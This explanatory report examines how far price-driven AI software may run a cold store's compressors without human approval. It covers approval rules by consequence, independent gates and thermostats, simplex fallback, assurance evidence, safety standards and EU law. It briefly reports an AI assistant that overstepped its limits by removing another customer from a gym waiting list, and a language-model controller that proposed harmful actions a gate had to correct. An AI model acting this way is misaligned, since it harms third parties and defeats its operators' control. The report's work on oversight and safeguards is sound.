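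Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% to around 30%. Gamble and Gao measured the improvement against performance before AI control and attribute its growth to more training data, so the figures don't show how much Google gained by removing the manual step. The operators' complaint is also stronger evidence against advisory software than against sign-off, where a single click sends the command, although few operators would want to click 288 times a day.

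The cost argument against human approval is strong for frequent, small decisions. At €40 an hour, 17.7 hours of approvals a day cost about €700, while all the electricity for the example store's compressors costs €960 a day at €100 per megawatt-hour.

Speed matters less for a single large decision. If an approver takes ten minutes to answer, the example store's pause starts ten minutes late, which costs the store at most €66 even at the German peak of €994. Delay can cost much more in intraday trading, where the price may move before the approver answers.

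### What government agencies advise

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is the official advice closest to this subject. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, wrote it with the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies from five other countries. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025), a co-author, announced the guidance on 3 December 2025. It is voluntary and addresses owners and operators of critical infrastructure. A tyre recycler is probably outside that audience, but the advice applies to similar control equipment.

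The agencies don't ban AI from actively controlling operational technology without a human in the loop, but they advise owners to limit it because of safety concerns and delays in the AI's response. Staff can handle software's recommendations through the plant's existing process for approving changes, but when software controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators notice. For AI that is changing the control logic, the agencies suggest that a person step in when triggered by a safety threshold, another sensor or a change in the plant's state, so a "human in the loop" in this sense need not approve every command.

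The agencies are firmer about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, partly because the models can invent plausible but false information. The definition of safety they adopt includes damage to property, so it arguably covers spoiled food. On that reading, a language model should not decide how long a freezer may stay off, but it could still draft a schedule within limits that someone else has set.

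The agencies also tell owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control when the AI's performance or safety falls short. They give no figures because the right values depend on the plant. For the example store, the handover to the fallback controller at about −18.4 °C would be one such threshold. To preserve manual skills, the agencies recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other sensors and their own senses.

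Later guidance deals with AI agents more directly. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written in May with agencies from four other countries, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. People must approve high-impact actions beforehand. The system's designers or operators should classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility to decide which need approval, and should never leave that decision to the agent. The guidance is for office and business IT, and it refers readers to the December document for operational technology.

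Its recommendation that an uncertain agent stop and pass the problem to a person is risky for a cold store. Stopping is sensible when the agent is about to delete records, but if the compressors are already off, the food warms while the agent waits.

In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an AI assistant that removed another customer from a gym's waiting list to get its user a place and could not reverse the change. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in October three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for dealing with rogue agents.

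### Approval by consequence

An owner can require human approval only for actions with serious consequences, rather than for every action or none. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Microsoft has argued for sending only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a human reviewer. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes making reversibility a factor in deciding which actions need approval.

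In a cold store, reversibility depends on time. Anyone can restart a compressor, but a mistaken stop is reversible only if

$$\text{time to notice} + \text{time to respond} + \text{time to restart} < \text{allowable off-time}$$

With 20,000 tonnes at −22 °C, the off-time is 73 hours, so the morning shift can correct a mistake made the previous evening. With 1,000 tonnes at −19 °C, the off-time is 57 minutes. If someone needs 30 minutes to reach the site and the compressors take 20 minutes to restart, only seven minutes remain to notice the mistake.

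The table below sorts some actions for the store with 1,000 tonnes at −22 °C on a 25 °C day, when the off-time is about 3.7 hours. "Neither" means the software may act on its own within preset limits.

| Action | Can someone reverse it in time? | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the compressors after a planned pause | Yes | Neither |
| Pause them for 15 minutes | Yes, with hours to spare | Neither |
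| Switch off the under-floor heaters for an hour | Yes | Neither |
| Pause the compressors for two hours | Yes, if someone is on duty | Veto window |
| Stop the forklift chargers for the evening | Yes, if the shift supervisor objects early enough | Veto window |
| Pause the compressors for three hours | Barely, with about 20 minutes left after a restart | Sign-off |
| Sell three hours of electricity | Only by buying it back at an unknown price | Sign-off |
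| Change a temperature limit or stock figure | Yes, but it affects every later decision | Sign-off |
| Restart after a power cut that interrupted a defrost | No, a burst pipe is permanent | Sign-off |

The approval a command needs can change from day to day. At −19 °C, even a half-hour pause would need sign-off, while the full store could pause for three hours without it. A fixed program should therefore work out the type of approval needed before each action, using the measured temperature and the lowest plausible stock. A language model is a poor choice for this job. Yan tested one that sorted software tools by their consequences, and it would have failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked.

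The program also has to add up earlier actions. Otherwise the software could avoid sign-off for a three-hour pause by making twelve 15-minute pauses in a row. A monitor built by Hossain and colleagues detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 16 without its record of accumulated effects.

Sorting actions this way greatly reduces the workload. If one decision in 200 needs sign-off, 1,920 decisions a day produce about ten requests, and the approver can spend several minutes on each. This only works if the owner limits which actions need approval. Most people in Yan's experiment chose "ask" almost everywhere, and an owner who did the same would soon be back to hundreds of requests. Even when requests are rare, the approver can stop checking them carefully if every one is sound. An owner could test for this by occasionally sending the approver a clearly unsafe request,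 with its execution blocked, and recording whether the approver refuses it.

### When nobody answers before the deadline

Every request needs a deadline and a default action that the software takes if nobody replies. For most requests at a cold store, the safe default is to run the compressors. Suppose the store pauses them for two hours at 5 p.m., and at 6:30 the software asks to extend the pause by an hour. The extension would bring the food to about −18.7 °C, which is within the limit but close to it. If nobody has answered by 7 p.m., the compressors restart and the store forgoes the €120 it would have saved at an electricity price of €300 per megawatt-hour.

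The same default works when the store has already sold the electricity and nobody approves a repurchase. A missing approval, like the financial limits on trading, may cost the owner money, but it must not keep the cooling off.

Under a veto, silence may mean that the supervisor agrees or that the supervisor is absent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites findings by Anthropic that experienced users of AI agents approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agents more often. That suggests people can supervise actively without approving each step, but only while they are watching. A veto window should therefore open only after someone confirms they are on duty. If nobody does, the action should require sign-off.

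Sometimes both acting and waiting can cause harm. Suppose the power fails at 2 a.m. at an unattended cold store while a coil is defrosting. When power returns, restarting could burst a pipe, as it did at Millard, but waiting lets the food warm. The compressors should stay off until an engineer or an independent safety routine has released the pressure, because an ammonia leak can injure people. If the compressors can stay off for 3.7 hours and a restart takes 20 minutes, the engineer has less than three and a half hours to arrive and make the plant safe.

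The owner can't prevent every power cut, but can decide when the software may cause a similar interruption. If restarting after a planned pause could require an engineer, the software should not begin the pause unless an engineer has confirmed that they are close enough to arrive in time.

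## Limits outside the controller, and override

A limit inside the control software can fail when the software fails, and a faulty thermometer can give a wrong reading to both the optimiser and its temperature limit. A limit that must hold therefore needs a separate device with its own sensor and its own way to start or stop the machine.

For this reason, IEC 61511, an international standard for safety systems in process plants, normally calls for keeping them separate from the ordinary control system. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017) lists the standard's other reasons, which include easier testing and better protection against cyberattack. Separation also lets engineers change the control system freely, and they change it far more often than they change the safety system. This matters for price-driven software, which a vendor may update every month, while a thermostat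 can stay the same for years.

The separation between the safety system and the control system has to cover the sensors, the logic, the wiring and the valves or switches that act on the plant. If a second computer reads the same thermometer as the first, only the logic is separate. Canadian nuclear regulation goes further and requires complete separation of safety and control systems, according to *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*.

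### Interlocks, watchdogs, fallback and override

An interlock is a simple device or fixed logic, independent of the supervisory controller, that blocks or forces an action. The interlock in a lift keeps it from moving while the doors are open. In a cold store, one interlock might start the compressors when the food gets too warm, and another might shut down the plant when a detector finds ammonia. An interlock works no matter why the software sent a bad command. But it covers only the hazards that someone designed it for, and it can't make a broken compressor run.

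A watchdog timer is a countdown that a working program has to keep resetting. If the program crashes or loses its connection, the countdown reaches zero and triggers another device. A watchdog can't detect harmful commands from a program that is running normally. It can also miss a partial crash. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that the part of a program that checks the plant may stall while another part keeps sending the "still alive" signal that resets the countdown. The program should therefore reset the countdown only after completing a check with fresh measurements.

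A fallback controller replaces the autonomous software with conventional rules. It keeps the plant running without anyone present, but it fails if it depends on the same broken sensor as the software or takes over too late. A manual override lets a person replace the software's command with their own. People can respond to situations that no designer foresaw, but only if someone is there and understands what is wrong.

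These devices depend on one another. A separate survey, also called *Physical AI* (2026), points out that detecting a failure does not by itself prevent harm. A watchdog that detects a crash at midnight protects a cold store only if a fallback controller then runs the compressors.

### Google's eight mechanisms

Gamble and Gao listed eight safety mechanisms when DeepMind's software took direct control of cooling in Google's data centres in 2018. They described several of them in only a phrase each, so the right-hand column is partly inference.

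| Mechanism | Failure it answers |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | The AI favours an action whose effect it can't predict well |
| Two-layer verification | The AI sends a command that breaks a limit |
| Constant communication between cloud and site | The connection fails and the site is left with old commands |
| Continuous monitoring | The plant breaks a limit although every command looked acceptable |
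| Automatic failover to a neutral state | A limit is broken and nobody reacts |
| Smooth transfer | A sudden change of settings at the handover disturbs the plant |
| Rules and heuristics as backup | The AI is switched off but the servers still need cooling |
| Human override | Something happens that the automatic checks don't cover |

Two-layer verification comes closest to a limit outside the controller. The AI ran in the cloud, where it checked its commands against limits set by the data-centre operators. The control system at the data centre then checked them against its own limits before carrying them out, so a bug in the cloud software could not remove the local check. Uncertainty estimation, by contrast, was part of the AI and could fail along with it.

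The failover led to a "neutral state", which Gamble and Gao do not define. In a data centre, that state presumably kept the cooling on, since servers overheat without it. A cold store also needs a neutral state in which the compressors can run.

None of the eight mechanisms is an independent sensor. If the AI, the local checks and the backup rules all used the same faulty thermometer, most of the mechanisms would offer no protection. Gamble and Gao also give no figures for how often each mechanism intervened, so their list is more useful for designing safeguards than for judging how reliable they are.

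### A simple controller that can take over

The simplex architecture combines a complex controller with a simple, trusted one. The complex controller runs the plant as long as its commands are safe, and a decision module switches to the simple one when they are not. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) presented it in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* as a way for factories to install new software without risking a shutdown. In their demonstration, a computer balanced an inverted pendulum, which falls over without constant correction. Audience members could rewrite the control software while it was running and insert any bugs they liked. The researchers report that these changes could improve the control but not make it worse.

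*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the Boeing 777 as a working example. The aircraft has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a secondary controller that uses rules developed for the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the older rules can handle.

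That condition is essential because a system can be within its limits even when nothing can stop it from exceeding them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit the wall, but no brakes could stop it in time. The example cold store with 1,000 tonnes of food is in a similar position at −18.1 °C if its compressors are off and need 20 minutes to restart.

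The switch must therefore happen while the simple controller can still recover. According to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), designers commonly leave a margin based on the fastest rate of change and the time between checks. A cold store also needs to allow for the restart and for sensor error:

$$T_{\text{switch}} = T_{\max} - r\,(\Delta + t_{\text{restart}}) - e$$

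Here $r$ is the fastest rate of warming, $\Delta$ is the time between checks and $e$ is the largest likely sensor error. With 1,000 tonnes at −22 °C on a 35 °C day, the store warms by about 1.4 °C an hour. If the restart takes 20 minutes and the sensor may be wrong by 0.3 °C, a device that checks every minute has to switch at −18.8 °C, and one that checks every ten minutes at −19 °C. The handover at −18.4 °C suggested earlier assumed a 25 °C day and a perfect sensor.

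*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original simplex architecture protects only against faults in the complex controller, so the simple controller and the decision module must work correctly. The complex software must also be unable to alter them. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025) describes one design, BlueBox, that runs the two controllers on isolated hardware for this reason.

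Physical breakdowns are another gap in protection. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha explain in *RSimplex* that a breakdown can change how the plant behaves, so the original design no longer fits it. Suppose the example store has four compressors that draw 200 kW each, and two of them carry the load on a 25 °C day. If only one still worked after a switch at −18.8 °C, the store would keep warming and pass −18 °C less than an hour after the restart.

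The designer also has to decide when to return control to the complex controller. If this happened as soon as the store was slightly colder than −18.8 °C, control could switch back and forth, which Hobbs and colleagues call chatter, and wear out the compressors. The example store could avoid this by returning control only when the temperature has fallen to −21 °C and someone has found the cause.

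### Limits for the example cold store

The design below uses two protective devices, a gate and an independent thermostat. The gate is a small, separate controller that receives every command from the software and has its own thermometer. The thermostat has another thermometer of its own and doesn't use the gate. The settings are illustrative and assume that the store holds at least 1,000 tonnes whenever pauses are allowed.

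| Limit | Setting | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted commands | Pause the compressors, or choose a setpoint from −25 to −19 °C | Gate |
| Conditions for a pause | No coil defrosting, at least three working compressors, thermometers less than 0.5 °C apart | Gate |
| Longest pause | The time the store would take to warm to −19 °C | Gate |
| Expiry | Every command ends after ten minutes unless renewed | Gate |
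| Warming rate | A pause ends if the store warms faster than 1.4 °C an hour | Gate |
| Starts | One per compressor per hour | Gate |
| Restart | Check the coils, then start two compressors ten minutes apart | Refrigeration plant's controller |
| Last resort | Cooling starts at −18.8 °C | Independent thermostat |

**Commands.** The gate checks the state of the plant as well as a list of permitted commands, because the same command can be safe at one moment and dangerous at another. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (2026) gives the example of a machine with a light curtain, a beam that detects people. A command may be acceptable when the beam is clear and forbidden when something interrupts it. Similarly, pausing a compressor is safe at −22 °C and unsafe at −19 °C. After each command, the gate reads the value back from the plant, as Joo and Kim's safety layer does.

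The gate computes the longest allowed pause from the starting temperature, the weather and the lowest plausible stock. On a 25 °C day with stock at −22 °C, the limit is 2 hours and 44 minutes for 1,000 tonnes and more than 13 hours for 5,000 tonnes. The warehouse manager enters the stock figure at the gate each day, and without an entry the gate uses 1,000 tonnes. The software can't change the stock figure. The countdown begins whenever the compressors stop, even if they stop because the software raised the setpoint.

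**Expiry.** A command can be right when the software sends it and wrong a few minutes later. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes this problem in mobile networks, where a controller may decide to switch off equipment while traffic is low, just before it rises. If the software has to renew a pause in cooling every ten minutes, cooling resumes when the pause expires, even if the software has crashed or lost its connection. *Physical AI*, the survey that warns about partial crashes, recommends that every command have an expiry time and that the fallback start by then.

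**Starts.** The gate limits compressor starts by blocking the software from stopping a compressor that started less than an hour ago. Blocking restarts instead could be dangerous if the food was getting warm.

The restart sequence first checks that no coil contains hot, high-pressure gas, the hazard that caused the accident at Millard. It then starts two compressors, which together remove 600 kW of heat. When the store is at −18.8 °C on a 25 °C day, about 560 kW of heat enters, so two compressors are just enough to stop the warming. Running all four would cool the food faster but could set a costly new annual peak in power use. The sequence adds a third compressor only if the store is still warming 15 minutes later, as it would be on a 35 °C day.

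The independent thermostat triggers the same restart sequence, whatever the other thermometers show. Its probe belongs in the warmest part of the store, inside a block of material that warms about as fast as the outer cartons. A bare probe would react to the air and start the compressors too early. The thermostat should be wired so that cooling starts if its cable is cut or it loses power.

The ammonia detector and the emergency stop override everything in the table, because a thermostat that restarted the plant during a leak could injure people. If the coil check fails, the compressors also stay off until an engineer arrives.

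### A price spike with a failed thermometer

Suppose electricity costs €600 per megawatt-hour from 5 to 8 p.m. and €100 afterwards. The store holds 1,000 tonnes at −22 °C, and it is 25 °C outside. At 4:50 p.m. the main thermometer sticks at −22.1 °C. Both the software and the refrigeration plant's controller use this thermometer.

| Time | True temperature | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 5:00 | −22.0 °C | The software requests a two-hour pause. The main thermometer and the gate's are 0.1 °C apart, so the gate accepts and the compressors stop. |
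| 5:10 | −21.8 °C | The readings are 0.3 °C apart. The gate renews the pause. |
| 5:20 | −21.6 °C | The readings are just under 0.5 °C apart. The gate renews the pause again. |
| 5:30 | −21.4 °C | The readings are 0.7 °C apart. The gate refuses to renew the pause, triggers the restart sequence and calls a person. |
| 5:40 | −21.2 °C | The coil check is complete and one compressor starts. |
| 5:50 | −21.1 °C | A second compressor starts and the store stops warming. |

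The early restart costs the store roughly €250 in lost savings. Removing the software isn't enough to restart the compressors, because the refrigeration plant's own controller has a setpoint of −22 °C and a thermometer stuck at −22.1 °C. Under its normal rules, the controller would leave the compressors off, so the restart sequence has to ignore that thermometer.

Suppose the gate's thermometer has also stuck. At 7 p.m. the software requests an extension of the pause until 8, and a manager who sees the same false reading approves it. The true temperature is −19.8 °C. The gate's countdown still ends the pause at 7:44, when the store reaches −19 °C. Two compressors are running by 8:04, when the store is at about −18.6 °C.

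If the gate fails completely and leaves the compressors off, the independent thermostat triggers the restart at 7:55. Both compressors are running by 8:15, when the store is at about −18.4 °C. The food stays within its limit even though two thermometers and the gate have failed.

Without any of these devices, the software would end the pause at 8 p.m., but the stuck thermometer would keep the compressors off. The food would warm past −18 °C at 8:41 p.m. and reach about −9 °C by 6 a.m. if the night stayed as warm.

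Both protective devices rely on the refrigeration plant's controller to restart the compressors. If that controller fails too, the store depends on an alarm and a person who can start the compressors by hand.

### What a stop button stops

A stop button in a cold store could stop the control software or shut down the refrigeration plant. An ammonia leak calls for a shutdown, but if food is warming, the plant needs to keep cooling. The store therefore needs two clearly labelled buttons, one that turns off the software and returns the plant to normal cooling, and one that shuts down the plant in an emergency.

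Stopping the software doesn't necessarily undo its commands. If it has raised the setpoint from −22 to −19 °C, the refrigeration controller will keep the compressors off until the store warms to −19 °C, even after the program is closed. The button for normal cooling therefore has to restore the original setpoint as well as stop the software. If nobody presses the button, the command expires within ten minutes and the original setpoint returns. Neither the button nor the expiry cancels electricity trades, which remain binding after the software stops.

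An override button also works only if someone is there to press it, and the site may be empty at night. Staff who rarely run the plant by hand may have forgotten how. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate advise owners to include ways of bypassing or replacing an AI system in their safety and incident procedures. For the cold store, switching back to conventional automatic control is better than relying on manual operation, because pressing one button takes little skill.

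Staff should practise this during ordinary pauses and time how long the cooling takes to return. If it takes 30 minutes instead of 20, the thermostat has to act at about −19 °C instead of −18.8 °C, and the gate's limits have to move by the same amount.

Remote override lets a person intervene sooner but gives attackers another target. The agencies warn that AI can add ways to reach a plant from the internet, and they prefer systems that send data out without giving outsiders permanent access. The cold store could limit its remote button to restoring normal cooling, so that an attacker who took it over could waste electricity but not stop the compressors. Bypassing the thermostat would require a key at the site, and no remote command could override the ammonia detector.

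Gartner (2026), a consultancy, believes that misconfigured AI will shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028, and calls for a secure override mode that only authorised operators can use.

### Do tight limits remove the savings?

Limits on the software can reduce how much it saves. Gamble and Gao report that Google deliberately confined its AI to a narrower operating range for safety and reliability, accepting smaller energy savings, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. The system still achieved the improvement of around 30% described earlier. Gamble and Gao don't estimate what a wider range would have saved, so the result shows only that large savings are possible within narrow limits.

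For the example store, the pause time lost to the gate depends on the stock and the starting temperature. With 20,000 tonnes at −22 °C, the gate cuts the maximum pause from 73 hours to about 54, which makes no difference during a three-hour price spike. With 1,000 tonnes, it cuts the maximum from 3.7 hours to 2.7. The lost hour would be worth about €200 at the example's prices, but only if the spike lasted at least 3.7 hours. If the store starts at −19 °C, the gate rules out the entire 57-minute pause that would otherwise be possible.

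Limits cause the most trouble when the plant normally operates very close to them. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, tested a rule-based gate on a simulated distillation column controlled by a language model. Of the gate's 590 interventions, 534 came when the target was on a safety limit. Placing the target there made the column impossible to operate properly, even when the model behaved well. But the gate also corrected 318 harmful proposals, so removing it would have been a poor solution.

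Needless interventions can also make a plant less safe, because people may switch the protection off. Hobbs and colleagues describe an automatic system that pulls F-16 fighter jets out of a dive before they hit the ground. During its development, one pilot indicated that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn it off. The designers ranked avoiding harm and interference above preventing collisions in their requirements, which helped pilots accept the system. A warehouse manager might similarly be tempted to bypass a thermostat that ended a harmless pause every afternoon.

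For the cold store, starting colder is a better remedy than changing the limits. Holding 1,000 tonnes at −22 °C instead of −19 °C takes about 7% more cooling, which costs roughly €60 a day at €100 per megawatt-hour. In the example, a pause of 2 hours and 44 minutes saves about €550. The owner can keep most of that saving by pre-cooling only before expected price spikes.

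## What evidence would justify autonomy

After fitting the gate and the thermostat, an owner still has to decide whether the software may pause the compressors without human approval. To decide, the owner needs assurance, which is justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An assurance case sets out the grounds for that confidence as a safety claim, an argument for the claim and evidence for each step of the argument.

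Testing and certification contribute to assurance but can't replace it. A test shows only what happened in the situations somebody tried. A certificate records that an outside body found that a product met a list of requirements, but the product may still be wrong for the site. For example, a certified thermostat gives little protection if the installer put its probe in the coldest corner of the store.

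### An assurance case for the cold store

The top claim has to be specific enough that evidence could prove it false. For the example store, it could be that "in fewer than one price spike in 1,000, a pause ordered by the software lets food warm above −18 °C or causes an ammonia leak." The claim would apply only when the store holds at least 1,000 tonnes of stock and the outside temperature is no higher than 35 °C.

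The figure of 1 in 1,000 is illustrative. A pause of 2 hours and 44 minutes saves about €550, so if every breach destroyed €2 million of food, the store would need a breach rate below about 1 in 3,600 pauses to break even. A rate of 1 in 1,000 makes sense only if most breaches would be slight.

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The software can send only permitted commands | Review of the gate's program, attempts to send forbidden commands |
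| A permitted pause ends before the food reaches −19 °C | Heat calculation, checked against hour-long pauses at a known tonnage |
| The store holds at least 1,000 tonnes whenever pauses are allowed | Stock counts compared with the figures entered at the gate |
| No food is warmer than the thermostat's probe | Temporary probes in outer cartons, especially near the doors |
| If the software and the gate fail, the thermostat calls for cooling at −18.8 °C | Regular tests in which someone warms the probe |
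| Two compressors run safely within 20 minutes of any call for cooling | Timed restarts, plus interrupted defrosts tried on the real control program with simulated pipes |

The last sub-claim is the weakest, because every automatic safeguard restarts the compressors through the refrigeration plant's own controller. Every pause, even a well-chosen one, ends in a restart. If that controller failed once in 500 restarts, the store would miss its target however good the software was, unless someone started the compressors by hand in time.

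### Gathering the evidence

Hazard analysis comes first because it determines what the later tests should cover. Engineers ask what happens if the software sends each command at the wrong moment, fails to send it, or keeps it in force too long. For "pause the compressors", the hazards include warm food, a pause that begins during a defrost, and two short pauses that add up to a long one. The analysis can't show that the list of hazards is complete or how likely each one is.

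Simulation is the cheapest way to test a controller at prices the market has not yet reached. Engineers can run the controller at the EU intraday cap of €9,999 per megawatt-hour, at the floor of −€600 and with prices missing. An even better test is to raise the price step by step until the controller breaks a limit. This would expose the flaw in the controller described earlier, which plans one hour ahead and lets the 1,000-tonne store exceed its limit once the price passes about €700. Replaying a year in which prices stayed below €300 would miss that flaw. But even 3,000 simulated spikes without a broken limit are little evidence that the controller can handle a hazard missing from the simulator, such as a warm pallet by the door.

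In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the real gate, thermostat and plant controller to a simulated cold store. They can unplug the network cable during a pause, freeze a thermometer reading or cut the power halfway through a defrost. Interrupting the real defrost program at every step would probably have revealed the error that burst the pipe at Millard. The test also catches wrong units and slow responses, but it can't show whether a worn compressor will start.

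Next, the software can run in parallel, reading live data and logging the commands it would have sent while the old controller runs the plant. This exposes bad price feeds, mislabelled sensors and commands that an engineer would never accept. It reveals less about the consequences of the commands, because the plant never carries them out. Suppose the software logs a command to pause cooling for two hours in the morning. The pause would have left the 1,000-tonne store about 2.2 °C warmer, but in the parallel run the store is still at −22 °C. The software therefore bases its evening decision on a temperature that its own control would have changed.

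Staged release then gives the software authority in small steps. The early stages should allow pauses of about an hour with an engineer on site, because the owner would learn very little from a 15-minute pause. Fifteen minutes warms a store with 1,000 tonnes by 0.28 °C and one with 5,000 tonnes by 0.06 °C, a difference smaller than the 0.3 °C sensor error assumed earlier. An hour warms them by 1.1 °C and 0.2 °C, a difference that a thermometer can easily detect. Permission also has to depend on the weather, since a successful winter doesn't justify unsupervised pauses in August.

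Monitoring continues as long as the software has authority. It can catch slow changes such as worn door seals, drifting sensors or longer restart times, and the logs let the owner revise the assurance case. Monitoring detects some problems only after the damage has begun, so it can't justify the first unsupervised pause.

For language models, the later kinds of evidence hardly exist yet. Of the 66 studies that Neubauer and colleagues reviewed, four provided pilot-level evidence and none reported sustained operation.

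### What 20 clean price spikes show

Suppose the software has controlled the store through 20 price spikes without a violation. If the true chance of a violation is $p$ in each spike, a clean record of $n$ spikes has probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a record would be only 5% likely:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If the software handles 20 spikes without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 14%. Software that failed in one spike out of seven would still have about a 1-in-20 chance of getting through all 20.

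| Clean spikes | 95% upper bound per spike | Time needed at 20 spikes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 1 year |
| 100 | 3% | 5 years |
| 300 | 1% | 15 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 150 years |

A single violation along the way would raise the number needed for the last row to about 4,700.

The calculation holds only if the spikes are independent and future ones resemble those in the record, and neither can be safely assumed. The controller that breaks the limit above €700 would pass any number of spikes at €600, then fail at the German peak-hours price of €787. Twenty spikes with a full store are also weak evidence of how a controller would handle one when the store is nearly empty.

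Software updates cause a similar problem. If the vendor updates the controller every month, each version is in use for only one or two spikes, and two clean spikes leave the upper bound at 78%. The owner therefore needs an argument for why the old record applies to the new version, even though some updates change only a screen and the vendor can check the others by replaying old spikes in a simulator.

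A vendor with 150 similar stores could record 3,000 spikes in a year, counting each spike once for every store it affects. These records are useful evidence about faults that occur separately at each site, such as a stuck thermometer. They are much weaker evidence about faults in the shared software or price feed, because all 150 stores experience the same spike on the same day and would fail together.

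Counting only violations also ignores how close the temperature came to the limit. A store that never got warmer than −20 °C in 20 spikes provides better evidence than one that reached −18.1 °C in several of them. An engineer can use those margins to estimate how often the temperature would pass the limit, but they don't help predict sudden faults, such as a thermometer that sticks during the twentieth spike after 19 with comfortable margins.

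### Why simple protection carries the burden

Independent protection greatly reduces the evidence needed. Suppose the software and the gate together let a dangerous pause through in at most 14% of spikes. The combined rate is then below 1 in 1,000 if the thermostat fails in fewer than about 1 in 140 of those cases. Showing that takes about 415 tests without a failure, which staff could complete in 14 months by warming the probe once a day. Testing the software to the same standard would take 150 years of price spikes.

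Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the thermostat is no more likely to fail when the software has failed. Different sensors and separate wiring support that assumption, while a shared power supply would undermine it. Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so confidence in their product is only about 90%.

The shared restart needs separate evidence. A year of daily pauses with no failed restart gives an upper bound of about 0.8% on the failure rate, eight times the target. If a person called by an alarm at −19 °C could start the compressors by hand within the remaining 57 minutes nine times out of ten, the bound on unrecovered failures would fall to about 0.08%. That is most of the 1 in 1,000 allowance, before counting any software mistakes. A second way to start the compressors, bypassing the plant's controller, would probably help this store more than another year of testing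 the optimiser.

### How functional-safety standards treat learned software

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. IEC 61508 is the general international standard, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants. The standards grade a safety function by how often it may fail when needed. For functions needed less than once a year, the lowest grade allows fewer than one failure in 10 demands, and the next grade allows fewer than one in 100.

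Engineers can estimate how often hardware wears out, but software faults are systematic, so the same conditions produce the same failure until somebody changes the design. IEC 61508 deals with these faults mainly through a development process in which engineers write a specification, build the program from it and check each step. A learned controller gets its behaviour from data, so there may be no specification to check a particular decision against.

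The main international document on this difficulty is a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It notes that mature functional-safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it, and warns that learning from common cases can steer a model away from rare but critical ones. Price spikes fit that description. The report's definition of harm includes damage to property, which covers spoiled food.

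The report sorts AI by how it is used. Levels A and B cover AI inside a safety system or used to develop one. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often a protective device has to act. At level D, the AI has no effect on the safety function because engineers have separated it from that function and controlled its behaviour.

A second scale classifies the technology by how far engineers can justify it. Existing standards are enough for class I. Class II needs extra methods, and no adequate methods for class III were known when the report appeared. Deep-learning models are more likely to belong in class II or III. Levels A to C allow learning only during development, while level D also allows it during operation.

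Price-driven software for the cold store looks like level C, because frequent pauses mean the thermostat may be needed more often. If the software's model is in class III, the report offers no accepted way to justify that use. An owner could try to reach level D by designing the thermostat to handle a failure at every pause, so that the software's behaviour no longer affected the calculation. This is an interpretation of the scheme, which has no cold-store example, and an assessor might disagree.

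IEC 61511 also supports this division of labour. It lets engineers credit an ordinary control system with reducing a risk by at most a factor of ten, so a plant that needs a larger reduction must get the rest from other measures.

A technical report only gives information, but its planned successor, TS 22440, would set requirements. The first part covers both AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that protect equipment run by AI, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN. DIN still listed it as a project in May 2026. The third part, which contains examples, was a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project page, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Until the specification is final, a vendor that advertises compliance with it is referring to a draft.

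### When EU law treats the software as a safety component

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties, including risk management, logging and human oversight, on systems it classes as high-risk. For energy controllers, this classification depends mostly on whether the software is a "safety component". The European Commission proposed changes to the Act in November 2025, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) brought them into effect on 27 July 2026.

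Under the new definition, a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or if its failure endangers them. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also reproduces an exclusion for software used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, automation or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

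Software that pauses compressors to save money therefore falls outside the definition unless its failure could hurt somebody. The risk of an ammonia leak or spoiled vaccines would be a strong argument for including it. Spoiled frozen chips are a harder case, because the definition mentions property and the final exception does not. The law firm Orrick, in its *EU AI Act Update* (2026), reads the exception as covering human health and safety. Independent protection might be a reason to exclude the software, since its failure alone would then endanger nobody, but that argument is untested.

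A system is not high-risk merely because it is a safety component. It can qualify if it is used in critical infrastructure. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, this means supplying electricity, heat, gas or water, managing road traffic, or running critical digital infrastructure. The duties for this category apply from 2 December 2027. A warehouse uses electricity but does not supply it, so it is probably outside the category. Software that runs the boilers of a district heating network is much closer to it.

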